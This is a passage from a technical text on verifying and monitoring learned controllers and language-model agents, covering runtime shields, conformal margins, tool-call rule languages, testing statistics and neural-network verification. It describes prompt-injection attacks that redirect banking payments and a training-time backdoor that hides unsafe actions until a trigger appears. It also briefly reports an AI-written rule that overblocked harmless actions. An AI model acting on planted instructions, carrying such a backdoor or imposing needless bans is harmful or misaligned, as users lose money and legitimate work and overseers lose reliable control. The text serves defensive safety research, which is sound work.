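Suppose a drone is flying at 10 metres per second, can accelerate or brake at 5 metres per second squared, and may accelerate for 0.3 seconds before braking begins. It could travel 3.2 metres before braking and 13.2 metres while braking, so with a position error of 2 metres, the monitor must trigger braking about 18.5 metres from the boundary. At 20 metres per second the distance is about 54 metres, so a fixed trigger line on the map would be too late for a fast drone or too early for a slow one. A tailwind that weakens braking would increase the distance further.

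Engineers also need a rule for returning control to the learned policy. If the policy regained control at 18.6 metres, it could fly straight back to the boundary, and the controllers could keep alternating. A longer return distance, such as 30 metres, prevents this rapid switching.

This design requires no proofs about the learned policy. But the trusted controller must work from every state in which it might take over. Hovering, for example, is safe only while the battery lasts. If the monitor and both controllers share a faulty position sensor, the system may never switch to the trusted controller.

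### Predicting with a measured margin

There is usually no formula for the path a learned policy will take, as there is for braking distance. A neural network could predict how close a drone will come to a wall in the next five seconds, but its errors have no known bound. Conformal prediction uses the network's errors on past flights to set a safety margin.

Engineers first record 99 calibration flights that they did not use to train the network. For each flight, they find the largest amount by which the network overestimated the distance at any step. For 90% coverage, the margin is the 90th smallest of these 99 errors. In general, with $n$ calibration flights and a permitted miss rate of $\alpha$, it is the error at position

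$$k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil=\lceil100\times0.9\rceil=90.$$

If the next flight resembles the calibration flights, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and in 90 of those places it is no larger than the margin. Suppose the margin is 1.5 metres and the monitor warns whenever the predicted distance is 1.5 metres or less. The drone will then hit a wall without an earlier warning on at most 10% of flights. This guarantee covers each flight only up to its first warning, because the drone's response makes the rest of the flight unlike the calibration flights.

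The 90% coverage guarantee is an average over possible sets of calibration flights. For a particular set of 99 flights, the true coverage usually lies between about 83% and 95%. Coverage is also measured over all flights, so if only 2% of flights would hit a wall, the monitor could miss every one of them and still meet its 90% guarantee. An operator who wants at most one unannounced collision in a thousand flights needs 99.9% coverage, which requires at least 999 calibration flights.

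The main assumption is that future flights resemble the calibration flights. Formally, the flights must be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. A new version of the policy or a change of season can break this assumption. More recent methods relax it in several ways:

- **A wider margin for a bounded change.** Suppose the probability of any event differs by at most 5 percentage points between calibration and use. Coverage can then fall by at most 5 points, so taking the 95th smallest error instead of the 90th restores the 90% guarantee. The engineers must be able to justify the 5-point bound.
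- **Weighted calibration flights.** If windy flights are twice as common in use as in calibration, each windy calibration flight can count for more. This works if the engineers know how the conditions have changed and the errors still behave the same way under given conditions.
- **A margin that adapts.** Adaptive conformal inference changes $\alpha$ after each flight. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.01, it lowers $\alpha$ by 0.009 when an error exceeds the margin and raises it by 0.001 when none does. The changes balance when one flight in ten exceeds the margin, so the long-run rate approaches 10% even if conditions change. But the margin widens only after errors have occurred, so the method does not guarantee 90% coverage for any particular flight.

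### Watching the assumptions

A monitor can also check whether the assumptions behind a shield, or behind a proof done before deployment, still hold. This can give an earlier warning than monitoring the safety requirement itself, because a drone can fly safely for weeks after its wind model becomes wrong.

Suppose a shield assumes that gusts occur on 10% of steps. A monitor counts the gusts in the last 200 steps and raises an alarm if there are at least 35. If the assumption is correct and gusts are independent, about 0.08% of windows trigger the alarm. If the true rate has risen to 20%, about 83% of windows trigger it, but at 15% less than a fifth do. A longer window would detect the smaller change more reliably but would take longer to respond.

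Engineers can check for sensor error by comparing two instruments. If two altimeters are each accurate to within 1 metre, their readings can differ by at most 2 metres, so a difference of 3 metres proves that at least one has exceeded its bound. Agreement doesn't prove that both are accurate, because the same fault can affect both. When only one sensor is available, the monitor can compare each reading with the position predicted from the previous one. A large difference may come from an error in the sensor or in the model of motion, but the safety proof may depend on both being accurate.

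Sensor errors can also make it unclear whether the system meets a requirement. If a drone's measured position can be off by up to 2 metres, a reading 1 metre outside restricted airspace does not show whether the drone is inside. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds verdicts for such cases. One means that the result is unknown but the monitor will never be able to report a violation, which an ordinary "undecided" verdict would not show.

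### The alarm problem

False alarms accumulate over a flight in the same way as crash risk. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 1,000 steps is again $1-0.999^{1000}\approx63\%$.

Suppose one flight in a hundred has a real problem, and the monitor always detects it. Out of 100 flights, about 62 of the 99 normal ones will have a false alarm, so fewer than 2% of the flights with an alarm have a real problem. Operators will soon ignore such alarms. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% per flight, the false-alarm rate per step must be about 0.005%.

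False alarms are often not independent. In the gust monitor, consecutive windows share 199 of their 200 steps, so one unusual run of gusts can keep the alarm on for many steps. If every false alarm lasts 10 steps and false alarms still cover 0.1% of steps, a new one starts on only 0.01% of steps. The chance of at least one false alarm during 1,000 steps is about 10%. Engineers should therefore count separate alarms on whole recorded flights, as well as measure the share of steps affected.

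Requiring two alarms in a row before the drone responds almost eliminates false alarms caused by independent errors. If the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% per step, the chance of two in a row somewhere in 1,000 steps is about 0.1%. This rule delays the response by one step, so the switching distance must allow for the delay, and it does not help against lasting errors such as sun glare on a camera. More disruptive responses can also require stronger alarms. For example, the drone might slow down after a weak alarm but land only after a strong one.

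### Writing rules for language-model agents

Language-model agents act through tools, which are programs that send payments, delete files or change bookings. These agents have no braking distance to monitor, but each tool call is a separate event that software can hold back while it checks a rule.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. For example, when the agent tries to make a bank transfer, a rule can check whether the recipient is outside the user's family and, if so, ask the user for approval. A rule can also stop the agent, run a predefined action or ask the language model to reconsider. The software can check rules before an action, after its result arrives and when the agent finishes, but only a check before the action can prevent it.

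Many policies also depend on what happened earlier. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes two recorded banking runs that make the same three calls: read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. In one run the money goes to a supplier who appears in the transaction history, and in the other it goes to an account number that an attacker placed in an email. Because the calls are the same, a rule must check more than their type to distinguish the runs, for example by requiring the payee to appear in earlier account data.

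Researchers have written such rules in several formal languages. *MENTOR* (2026) uses LTL for the order of calls and a constraint solver for their arguments. *Sapien* (2026) describes permitted sequences with regular expressions extended to compare data between calls. A call may proceed only if the calls so far, including the new one, can still be extended to a permitted sequence.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) uses policies written in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. The rules can refer to the previous relevant event, any earlier event, or a condition that has held since some event. The system allows a call only if it has a permit, meets every requirement and matches no prohibition. It blocks the call if data for a check are missing.

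### Who decides the facts

A rule is only as reliable as the facts it uses. *NOMOS* (2026) takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the agent's own claims, and decides in microseconds. Sankar and colleagues use a snapshot of the database and a record of earlier calls. An agent therefore cannot satisfy a rule just by claiming that the customer has approved. MENTOR needs a language model to label facts in natural-language text, so a labelling error can produce a wrong decision even when the solver works correctly.

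*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) relies more heavily on language models. It uses GPT-4o to extract rules from policy documents and translate them into linear temporal logic (LTL). The system groups the rules by action and learns a weight for each rule. When an action is proposed, the system collects evidence, checks the relevant rules and compares how well taking the action and not taking it fit the weighted rules, so an action that breaks a low-weight rule may still pass.

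On its paper's own benchmark of web agents, ShieldAgent classified about 91% of cases correctly and identified 90.1% of the rules that agents had broken. It wrongly flagged 4.8% of safe cases. If its errors are independent, a user who runs 20 harmless tasks has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Each case took 31 to 34 seconds, while AgentSpec's checks took about 1 to 3 milliseconds. When ShieldAgent gave feedback to a running agent on GitLab tasks, the share of successful tasks that also complied with policy rose from 22.8% to 50.7%.

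### What enforcement achieved

Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent risky instructions from 25 categories. Their rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run. Two categories had no flags because the agent's programs did not contain the requested flaw. In the other 23 categories, the rules flagged 91% of programs. Reviewers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run. In a test with a simulated household robot, the rules prevented every hazardous task, while success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The team wrote the rules from descriptions of the tested risks, so the results do not measure protection against unforeseen ones.

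OpenAI's o1, another 2024 model, also wrote rules from examples. Its rules caught 87% of the risky programs in the remaining test cases. Some protected only the files named in the examples, and one banned a robot from pouring anything, even water onto a houseplant.

Sankar and colleagues tested five small and medium-sized models on simulated customer-service tasks. Without a guard, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data, in 28 of 1,390 episodes. With the guard, they made none. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the guard only refused calls. When it also explained which rule the call had broken, success was 70.9%, and the drop from 72.7% could be due to chance. The explanation also reduced repeated attempts at blocked calls.

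*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that small checks before each call can also raise an agent's task success, because a forbidden change to a database may make the task impossible to complete.

A strict policy can still make an agent useless for many tasks. In a second test by Sankar and colleagues, attackers gave agents harmful instructions, and the guard let the agents read data but not change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where harmless tasks rarely required changes, success on those tasks stayed at about 75% while attack success fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

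Sankar and colleagues prove that their program admits a call only if the formal policy permits it. The proof does not cover whether the formal policy matches the written one, whether the database snapshot is accurate, or whether the system correctly interprets a conversation as consent. The guarantee also requires every call with consequences to pass through the guard.

### Missing records and harmful words

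Kekatos and colleagues tested five general rules on recorded runs, each requiring approval before a type of risky action. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark of attacks on agents, the rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks and 29.3% of harmless runs. The recordings contained no approvals, so a rule against unapproved transfers flagged every transfer. For banking, requiring a known payee instead of approval reduced the share of harmless runs flagged from 44% to 24%, but detection fell from 79.2% to 70%. The recordings had no timestamps, so the researchers could not test a rule such as "the user must have consented within the last 24 hours".

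The general rules gave a warning before the final harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks, only at that call in 17.7%, and never in 29.9%. A warning at the call itself is early enough to prevent harm only if the software can hold the call back, rather than just read the log afterwards.

Other harms do not show up in the sequence of calls. An agent can give dangerous medical advice or reveal a secret in its reply without using a forbidden tool. On R-Judge, a benchmark that includes many such cases, the general rules flagged only 23.6% of unsafe records, along with 16.3% of safe ones. In the customer-service and travel tests by Sankar and colleagues, attacks that did harm through the reply succeeded in 30.2% of episodes with the guard and 41.0% without it. Detecting these harms requires a separate check of the text's meaning.

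A tool call can also be too general for a rule to judge. A shell command, which instructs the operating system directly, might list a folder or erase a disk. Sankar and colleagues' guard blocks such calls when it cannot determine their effect, so it also blocks harmless ones.

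## Testing and verifying a trained policy

A runtime monitor can only report on flights already under way. Before the first delivery, the operator needs evidence that the finished policy is safe, usually from test flights.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose the drone completes 300 test flights without a crash. If its true crash probability is $p$ and the flights are independent, the chance of such a record over $n$ flights is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

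$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The bound is about 1% for 300 flights. Supporting a claim that the crash rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million flights without a crash, or 57 years of continuous flying at ten minutes per flight.

Each crash during testing increases the number of flights required. To show with 95% confidence that a policy crashes on at most three flights per hundred, engineers need 99 flights if none ends in a crash, 157 if one does and 208 if two do. They must choose the number of flights before they start, because the 95% confidence level no longer applies if they keep flying until the results look good enough.

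Choosing the best of several policies by their test results causes a similar error. If ten policies each crash on 1% of flights and each flies 300 times, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will have no crashes. A policy chosen because it had no crashes needs a new test.

As with calibration flights, the bound applies only to the conditions from which the engineers drew the test flights. Three hundred flights from one rooftop in a calm week provide little evidence of how the policy will perform from other rooftops or in autumn storms.

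Evidence about one policy can support a claim about another if the two behave almost alike. *SPoRt* (2025) starts from a base policy whose violation probability it bounds from sampled runs, then trains a new policy for the task while limiting how far the two differ. A simple version of the argument compares action probabilities. If the new policy never makes an action more than $\alpha$ times as likely as the base policy does, then any flight of $T$ steps is at most $\alpha^T$ times as likely, so

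$$\Pr_{\text{new}}[\text{violation}]\le\alpha^T\,\Pr_{\text{base}}[\text{violation}].$$

With a base probability of 1% and 100 steps, a ratio of 1.01 gives a bound of 2.7%, while a ratio of 1.1 gives a useless bound far above 100%. The operator can therefore choose between a strong guarantee and the freedom to pursue more reward, but over long episodes even a little freedom greatly weakens the guarantee.

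### Looking for rare failures

Some failures are too rare for ordinary testing but easy to provoke. Suppose a drone crashes only if three gusts in a row hit it beside a particular building, and each gust independently has a 10% probability. The drone then crashes on one flight in a thousand, and estimating that rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 100,000 simulated flights.

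Importance sampling needs far fewer flights. The engineers raise the simulated gust probability at those three steps to 50%, so that the drone crashes on one flight in eight. They correct for this by counting each simulated crash as $(0.1/0.5)^3=0.008$ of a crash, so the estimate averages $0.125\times0.008=0.001$, which is the true rate. About 700 flights give the same accuracy. But extra gusts reveal only failures that involve gusts. If the drone also crashes when low sun blinds its camera, the estimate will miss those crashes.

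An optimiser can also search for failures directly. It varies the wind, the starting point and the position of obstacles, and keeps the changes that reduce the flight's robustness, which is the margin by which the flight meets a requirement written in signal temporal logic. Negative robustness means the flight violated the requirement, and engineers can then replay and study the failure. Because the optimiser picks the conditions, the search does not measure how often the policy fails. A search that finds no failure does not prove that the policy is safe.

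Both approaches work poorly if someone has hidden the failure on purpose. *PNAct* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone who controls training can give a policy a backdoor. The policy behaves normally until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in its surroundings, and then it takes unsafe actions. This is a risk for anyone who outsources training or downloads a finished policy.

In simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25, most of the altered policies had a mean cost below the limit in normal episodes and above it when the trigger was present. One car's mean cost was 16.7 without the trigger and 46.8 with it. The car also earned more reward with the trigger, so there was no drop in performance to reveal the backdoor.

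Random tests are unlikely to find a backdoor's trigger. If the trigger requires three objects to be in specific cells, and each object could be in any of 100 cells, random placement produces it once in a million episodes on average. Searching for it with an optimiser is also hard, because putting two of the objects in the right cells may not change the policy's behaviour. Guo and colleagues found that existing defences address backdoors that reduce reward but not those that raise cost. An operator can train the policy in-house or insist on knowing who trained it. A shield or safety filter also limits the damage, because it checks each action regardless of why the policy chose it.

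### Checking every input to a network

A neural-network verifier checks all the inputs in a region at once. Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, write each property as a condition on the inputs and one on the outputs. For example, whenever the sensors show an obstacle less than half a metre ahead, the network must not give "fly forward" the highest score. The verifier proves the property, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time.

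Verification can find faults that tests miss. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, examined five policies that had no collisions in 100 trials, and verification found inputs on which each of them would act unsafely. A run of 100 trials without a collision is only enough evidence that the collision rate is below about 3%. Some unsafe inputs may never occur in practice, such as distance readings that no real room could produce, so engineers need to check whether the inputs that verification finds can occur.

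The fastest verifiers use bound propagation. They start with the range of each input and calculate the range of every neuron, layer by layer. Most networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs $\max(0,z)$ for an input $z$. If $z$ lies between −1 and 3, the output lies between 0 and 3.

These ranges always contain the true values, but they can be much too wide. Take a network with one input $x$ between 0 and 1 and two neurons that both compute $\max(0,x)$. The output is the first neuron minus the second, so it is always zero. Bound propagation gives each neuron the range $[0,1]$ and then subtracts:

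$$[0,1]-[0,1]=[-1,1].$$

The method does not keep track of the fact that both neurons have the same value, so it allows for the case where the first is 1 and the second is 0, which can never happen. If the property requires an output below 0.1, the verifier cannot prove the property, even though it holds.

Splitting the input range tightens the bound on the output. For $x$ between 0 and 0.5, the bound is $[-0.5,0.5]$, and if the full range is split into 100 equal pieces, it is $[-0.01,0.01]$ on each. But splitting each input of a ten-input network into 100 pieces gives $10^{20}$ combinations to check.

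A better method keeps a formula for each neuron instead of a plain range. In the example, both neurons equal $x$ over the whole region, and $x-x=0$ gives the exact answer at once. The formula is no longer exact if a neuron can be on either side of zero. For $x$ between −1 and 1, the verifier can enclose the neuron between two straight lines:

$$\frac{x}{2}\;\le\;\max(0,x)\;\le\;\frac{x+1}{2}.$$

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one leaves $\tfrac12$, so the output lies in $[-0.5,0.5]$. This is half as wide as the $[-1,1]$ that plain ranges would give, but still not zero. If the verifier then splits the region at $x=0$, each neuron is a single straight line on each half and the answer is exact.

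Exact solvers make such splits systematically. They describe each undecided neuron with a variable $d$ that must be 0 or 1. If the neuron's input $z$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, its output $h$ must satisfy

$$h\ge0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le u\,d,\qquad h\le z-l(1-d).$$

These conditions force $h=z$ when $d=1$ and $h=0$ when $d=0$. The solver then searches for an input that meets the property's first condition and breaks its second. If none exists, the property holds for every input in the region.

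The difficulty is that the number of on/off patterns doubles with each undecided neuron, so thirty of them have about a billion patterns. Marchesini and colleagues note that the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. In practice, verifiers combine the two methods, using bound propagation to settle most neurons with little computation and the solver to split only on the rest.

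Marzari's 2026 thesis, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, develops ways to measure how much of the input region is unsafe and to locate the unsafe parts, which a yes-or-no verification result doesn't show. It also uses verification to choose between trained policies. If three policies fly equally well in tests but one violates the property on a much smaller part of the region, that policy is the better choice.

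### From one decision to the whole flight

A proof about one decision does not show that the whole flight is safe. Suppose a verifier proves that the drone from the Simplex example always brakes when a wall is less than 2 metres away. That drone needed 10 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, so at that speed it could satisfy the property and still hit the wall.

A series of harmless decisions can also add up to a failure. Marzari's thesis describes a navigation robot that usually reached its target, but verification found a set of sensor readings at which it got stuck switching between the same movements forever. No single movement was dangerous. The robot escaped the loop when researchers placed another obstacle in view, which changed its observation.

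Closed-loop verification covers the whole cycle, in which the network chooses an action, the drone moves, and the sensors supply the next input. *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components* (2018) argued that this is more valuable than studying the network alone. Closed-loop verification also requires a model of the drone's motion and sensors.

The most direct method starts with a set of possible states and calculates a set containing every state the drone could reach after one step, then after two, and so on. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the flight is safe for that number of steps. But each calculation makes the set wider than it should be, and the next step starts from the widened set. If each step makes the set 10% too wide, after 50 steps it is about 117 times its true width and probably overlaps a building, even if the flight is safe.

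Induction can prove that a drone stays safe on flights of any length. In the simplest form, the verifier shows that the drone starts in a safe state and that every safe state leads to another safe state. The second condition is often false for states that the drone never visits. With $k$-induction, the verifier may assume that the last $k$ states were all safe, which rules out many of those cases, but it must check the first $k$ steps separately. It must also verify $k$ copies of the network at once, because the proof covers $k$ decisions in a row.

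Katz and Barrett used $k$-induction for liveness properties and trained aerospace controllers with this kind of verification in mind. One way to prove a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens, is to show progress. If a robot always gets at least 10 centimetres closer to its target within five steps, it covers 20 metres in at most 1,000 steps. The robot stuck in a loop would fail this check.

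### Calculating the risk of a finished policy

When the environment has a finite number of states and known probabilities, engineers can calculate a policy's exact risk without any test flights. A fixed policy leaves no choices open, so the MDP becomes a Markov chain, a model with states and probabilities but no actions:

$$P_\pi(s'\mid s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

Let $v(s)$ be the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from $s$. It is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 in any state from which no unsafe state is reachable. In every other state,

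$$v(s)=\sum_{s'}P_\pi(s'\mid s)\,v(s').$$

This is a set of linear equations, one per state. Probabilistic model checking mainly involves solving them, and tools such as PRISM and Storm automate it. To check a rule about the order of events, the engineers use the product MDP, as they did for shields.

The fixed-wing drone from the earlier example flies east towards a building in column 4, with a 10% chance of a gust at each step. Under its trained policy, it turns south in row 3 and flies straight in row 2, except in column 3, just before the building. There it turns south 95% of the time and flies straight the other 5%.

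| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | 1.45% | 1.45% | 10% |
| Row 2 | 1.45% | 1.45% | 0.5% |

In column 3, row 2, the drone crashes only if it flies straight and a gust follows, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5%. In row 3 the risk is 10%, as before. From column 2, row 2, the risk is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.45%. This policy meets a limit of three crashes per hundred flights.

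The shield's minimal risk was zero throughout row 2, whereas this table gives the risk of the policy that will actually fly. The calculation also needs to cover only the states this policy can reach, which may be a small part of the map.

Engineers have to run the network once in every reachable state to find its action probabilities. If the policy has a memory, the state must include the contents of that memory. The state must also include anything that could trigger a backdoor. For example, a backdoor that depends on the position of a parked van will go unnoticed if the model of the environment doesn't include the van.

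### Certificates

A drone's position and speed are continuous, so no finite list of equations can cover its states. A certificate instead uses a function over states, and the policy is safe if that function meets a few conditions everywhere. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) describes certificates as concise proofs that can be learned from data together with the policy.

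Without randomness, the function can be a barrier function of the kind that safety filters use, but the proof must now show that the policy's own commands never need correcting. Suppose the robot in the corridor with a wall at 10 metres chooses its velocity as 0.4 times its distance from the wall, and updates it every 0.1 seconds. If $h$ is the distance now, the distance after one update is

$$h'=h-0.1\times0.4\,h=0.96\,h.$$

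If $h$ is positive, so is $h'$, whatever the position. One line of algebra covers infinitely many states and an unlimited number of steps.

With random gusts, the value may sometimes get worse, so the conditions apply to its average. A supermartingale certificate is a function $V$ that is never negative and satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s\big]\le V(s)\ \text{ outside the unsafe states},\qquad V(s_0)\le1,\qquad V(s)\ge100\ \text{ in unsafe states}.$$

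These conditions guarantee that the drone reaches an unsafe state with a probability of at most 1%. If we stop each flight as soon as it becomes unsafe, the average of $V$ starts at no more than 1 and never rises. If a fraction $p$ of flights has become unsafe by some step, those flights contribute at least $100p$ to the average, and the others contribute at least 0 because $V$ is never negative. Therefore $100p\le1$, so $p$ is at most 1%. This holds at every step, so the bound covers flights of any length.

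As an example, take a drone that starts 3 metres from a wall in an otherwise open field. At each step its policy moves it 1 metre away, except that with a probability of 10% a gust pushes it 1 metre closer. If $d$ is the distance in metres, the function $V(d)=100/9^d$ is a certificate:

$$0.1\times\frac{100}{9^{d-1}}+0.9\times\frac{100}{9^{d+1}}=\frac{100}{9^d}\,(0.9+0.1)=V(d).$$

$V$ is 100 at the wall and $100/729\approx0.14$ at the start, so the chance of ever hitting the wall is at most 0.14%. The total risk stays small over an unlimited flight because the risk at each step shrinks as the drone moves away from the wall.

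The guarantee depends on the assumed gust probability. If gusts actually occur on 20% of steps, $V$ rises on average and the proof fails. The chance of a crash is then $(0.2/0.8)^3\approx1.6\%$, more than ten times the certified figure.

Many policies carry some risk at every step, so no useful certificate of this kind exists for them. A weaker condition lets the average of $V$ rise by up to $c$ per step. The probability of a violation over $N$ steps is then at most $(V(s_0)+cN)/100$. With a starting value of 0.5, a rise of 0.001 per step and 500 steps, the bound is again 1%.

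A certificate is useful because checking it is separate from finding it. *Certificates in AI* (Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia, 2026) applies this idea to machine learning in general and calls for systems that produce a result together with a certificate that others can verify. With a sound check, engineers do not have to trust either the policy or the network that proposed $V$, even if both are opaque. A failed search for a certificate is inconclusive, because the policy may be unsafe or the search may have missed a certificate that exists.

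### Learning a certificate from counterexamples

In a presentation on neural certificates, Gao writes the problem as $\exists V\,\exists g\,\forall x\;\Phi(V,g,x)$. There must be a certificate $V$ and a controller $g$ such that the conditions $\Phi$ hold for every state $x$. Optimisation is good at the first part, finding candidates, and a solver is needed for the second, checking all states. This leads to a loop:

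1. The learner trains a candidate $V$ on a sample of states until it meets the conditions there.
2. The verifier looks for any state in the whole region where a condition fails.
3. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its sample and trains again.
4. If there is none, $V$ is a valid certificate.

The robot in the reachability example can brake at 1 metre per second squared before a wall at 10 metres. The learner might start with the distance to the wall, $h=10-x$, as its barrier function. This candidate passes on the sampled states if the robot is slow or far from the wall in all of them. The verifier then returns a counterexample, $x=9.9$ with a speed of 1 metre per second. The candidate marks this state as safe with a margin of 0.1 metres, but the robot needs 0.5 metres to stop. After enough such counterexamples, the learner may arrive at something close to the function from the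 reachability analysis, $10-x-v^2/2$.

If the counterexample is a real fault in the policy, such as the robot accelerating towards the wall from a state it can reach, the loop has to change the policy as well as the certificate. Boetius and Leue (2024) use counterexamples to repair an agent together with its safety critic, a network that estimates danger. The engineers can also shrink the region for which they claim safety, provided the robot cannot leave the smaller region.

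One common way to verify a condition for all states in a region is to divide the region into cells and evaluate the condition at the centre of each. A known limit on how fast the condition can change determines the margin needed at the centre to rule out a failure anywhere in the cell. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it did for reachability on a grid. The table shows the checking time with 100 cells per variable and a million checks per second.

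| State variables | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.01 seconds |
| 4 | 100 million | under 2 minutes |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 12 days |
| 12 | $10^{24}$ | 32 billion years |

Real verifiers are more efficient because they use large cells where the margin is wide and small ones only near the boundary, and they can apply bound propagation to a whole cell. But scale is still a problem in practice. Gao reports that one solver often handles reasonably small networks with smooth activation functions, and does so better than it handles polynomial certificates. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (Mandal, 2024) calls neural certificates hard to learn and even harder to verify, especially for complex systems. Kushwaha and Biron's 2026 review likewise names high-dimensional and partially observable tasks as the main barrier to wider use.

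Verification also requires equations for the environment. Without them, a certificate can only be tested on observed states. In *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024) monitor the running system and use the results to repair the policy and the certificate. This can remove faults, but not those in states the system never visited during monitoring.

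### Using a verifier during training

An ordinary cost signal indicates danger only after something goes wrong. If a simulated robot receives a cost of 1 for each collision, it has to collide many times before it learns which states are dangerous. Marchesini and colleagues suggest also using information about similar states. If flying or driving forward led to a collision in one state, the same action is probably dangerous in states like it. The algorithm can check which action the network would choose in those states without sending the robot there.

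Their measure, the violation, is the fraction of a region in which the policy would choose the forbidden action. An exact calculation would need a full verifier at every training step, which is far too slow. They estimate it by sampling $m$ states from each of the $n$ regions that contain the current state and running the network on all of them:

$$\text{violation}=\frac{\text{number of samples where the policy picks the forbidden action}}{m\,n}.$$

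If the policy would drive forward in 37 of 100 sampled states near a wall, the violation is 0.37, and the algorithm subtracts it from the reward. If an update lowers the count to 20, the penalty falls to 0.20. The agent is rewarded for this improvement before it has another collision, which would not happen with a cost for collisions alone.

Engineers write the first regions by hand, using facts such as the robot's size and speed. When the robot collides in a state that no region covers, the algorithm adds a fixed-size region around that state and forbids the action that caused the collision. *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) collects regions during training in a similar way.

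Marchesini and colleagues tested the method on robot navigation without a map. The robot received 11 laser distance readings and the direction and distance of its target. In some versions it could drive through obstacles by incurring a cost, which gave it an incentive to take unsafe shortcuts. They report that the violation penalty led to far fewer unsafe states than collision-based penalties and constraints did, and that the policies still earned good returns. After training, they used a real verifier to measure the finished policies' violation.

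In *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues (2025) add probabilistic guarantees for the sampled estimate. They report fewer unsafe states and better performance than existing methods on standard benchmarks and real robots. In general, about 740 random samples are enough to estimate a fraction to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, regardless of how many inputs the network has.

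A violation of zero at the sampled points is still weaker than a proof. If 300 samples show no violation, this means only that the unsafe part probably makes up less than 1% of the region. The samples are spread evenly over the region, but the robot might spend most of its time in that 1%. Training also treats the violation as a penalty, so the agent can still accept some violation in exchange for more reward.

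Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the method. The regions are hard to write without knowing how the robot moves, and each automatically generated region forbids only one action. If driving forward and turning left are both dangerous in a corner, the agent may learn to replace one with the other. Applying the method to camera images would need further research, since a box around an image's pixel values does not correspond to a set of similar scenes.

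Marzari, Donti and colleagues restart some training episodes in areas where the agent misbehaved, so that it practises the situations it handles badly. They do this less often as training continues, then use a verifier to measure how far the trained policy complies with the safety requirements. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) uses verification during training. It measures the gap between the property the engineers want and the strongest version that the current policy satisfies, and uses the size of that gap to set the strength of the training signal. If the policy should brake whenever an obstacle is within 2 metres but reliably does so only within 1.4 metres, the gap is 0.6 metres. Finding where a property starts to fail takes so much computation that the method measures only one parameter at a time.

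### Shielding only where verification failed

When a verifier finds regions where a policy is unsafe, engineers can retrain the policy and verify it again, or keep it and protect those regions in another way. Corsi and colleagues took the second approach. A shield that checks every action guarantees safety, but it can take far longer to compute than the policy itself, and it is unnecessary in regions where a proof already shows that the policy acts safely.

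One method divides the network's input space before deployment. A fast probabilistic tool first separates regions that look safe from those that may not be, and a formal verifier then checks the regions that look safe. The method then groups the unsafe regions and compresses their description. During operation, the system looks up whether the current input lies in an unsafe region and switches on the shield only if it does, so every action is either proven safe or covered by the shield.

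The preparation took about 1.4 to 2.3 hours. In the Particle World task, the selective shield was active on 29% to 45% of steps. A permanent shield multiplied computing time by about 31 to 40, and the selective one by 13 to 22. The reduction is somewhat smaller than the share of inactive steps suggests, probably because the lookup takes time at every step. It is still worthwhile, but a policy that only just fits on the drone's computer would be too slow with either shield.

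Corsi and colleagues skipped the formal verification step in their second task, navigation without a map. Regions that the probabilistic tool classifies as safe can therefore contain small unsafe areas where the shield stays off, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

The same idea works with a safety filter. In *Enhancing Safety and Explainability of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Environmental Monitoring Tasks*, a 2025 overview, Marzari, Trotti and colleagues describe a boat-like drone that monitors water quality. They first used a probabilistic method to search its policy for unsafe regions, then built a control barrier function that keeps the drone out of those regions and away from any obstacle it detects. A quadratic program corrects commands that would break either condition. The table shows results in a realistic simulator.

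| Policy | Success alone | Collisions alone | Success with filter | Collisions with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 84.2% | 11.22% | 87.0% | 0% |
| PPO with a penalty | 89.7% | 0.007% | 96.7% | 0% |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 84.0% | 0.001% | 94.0% | 0% |

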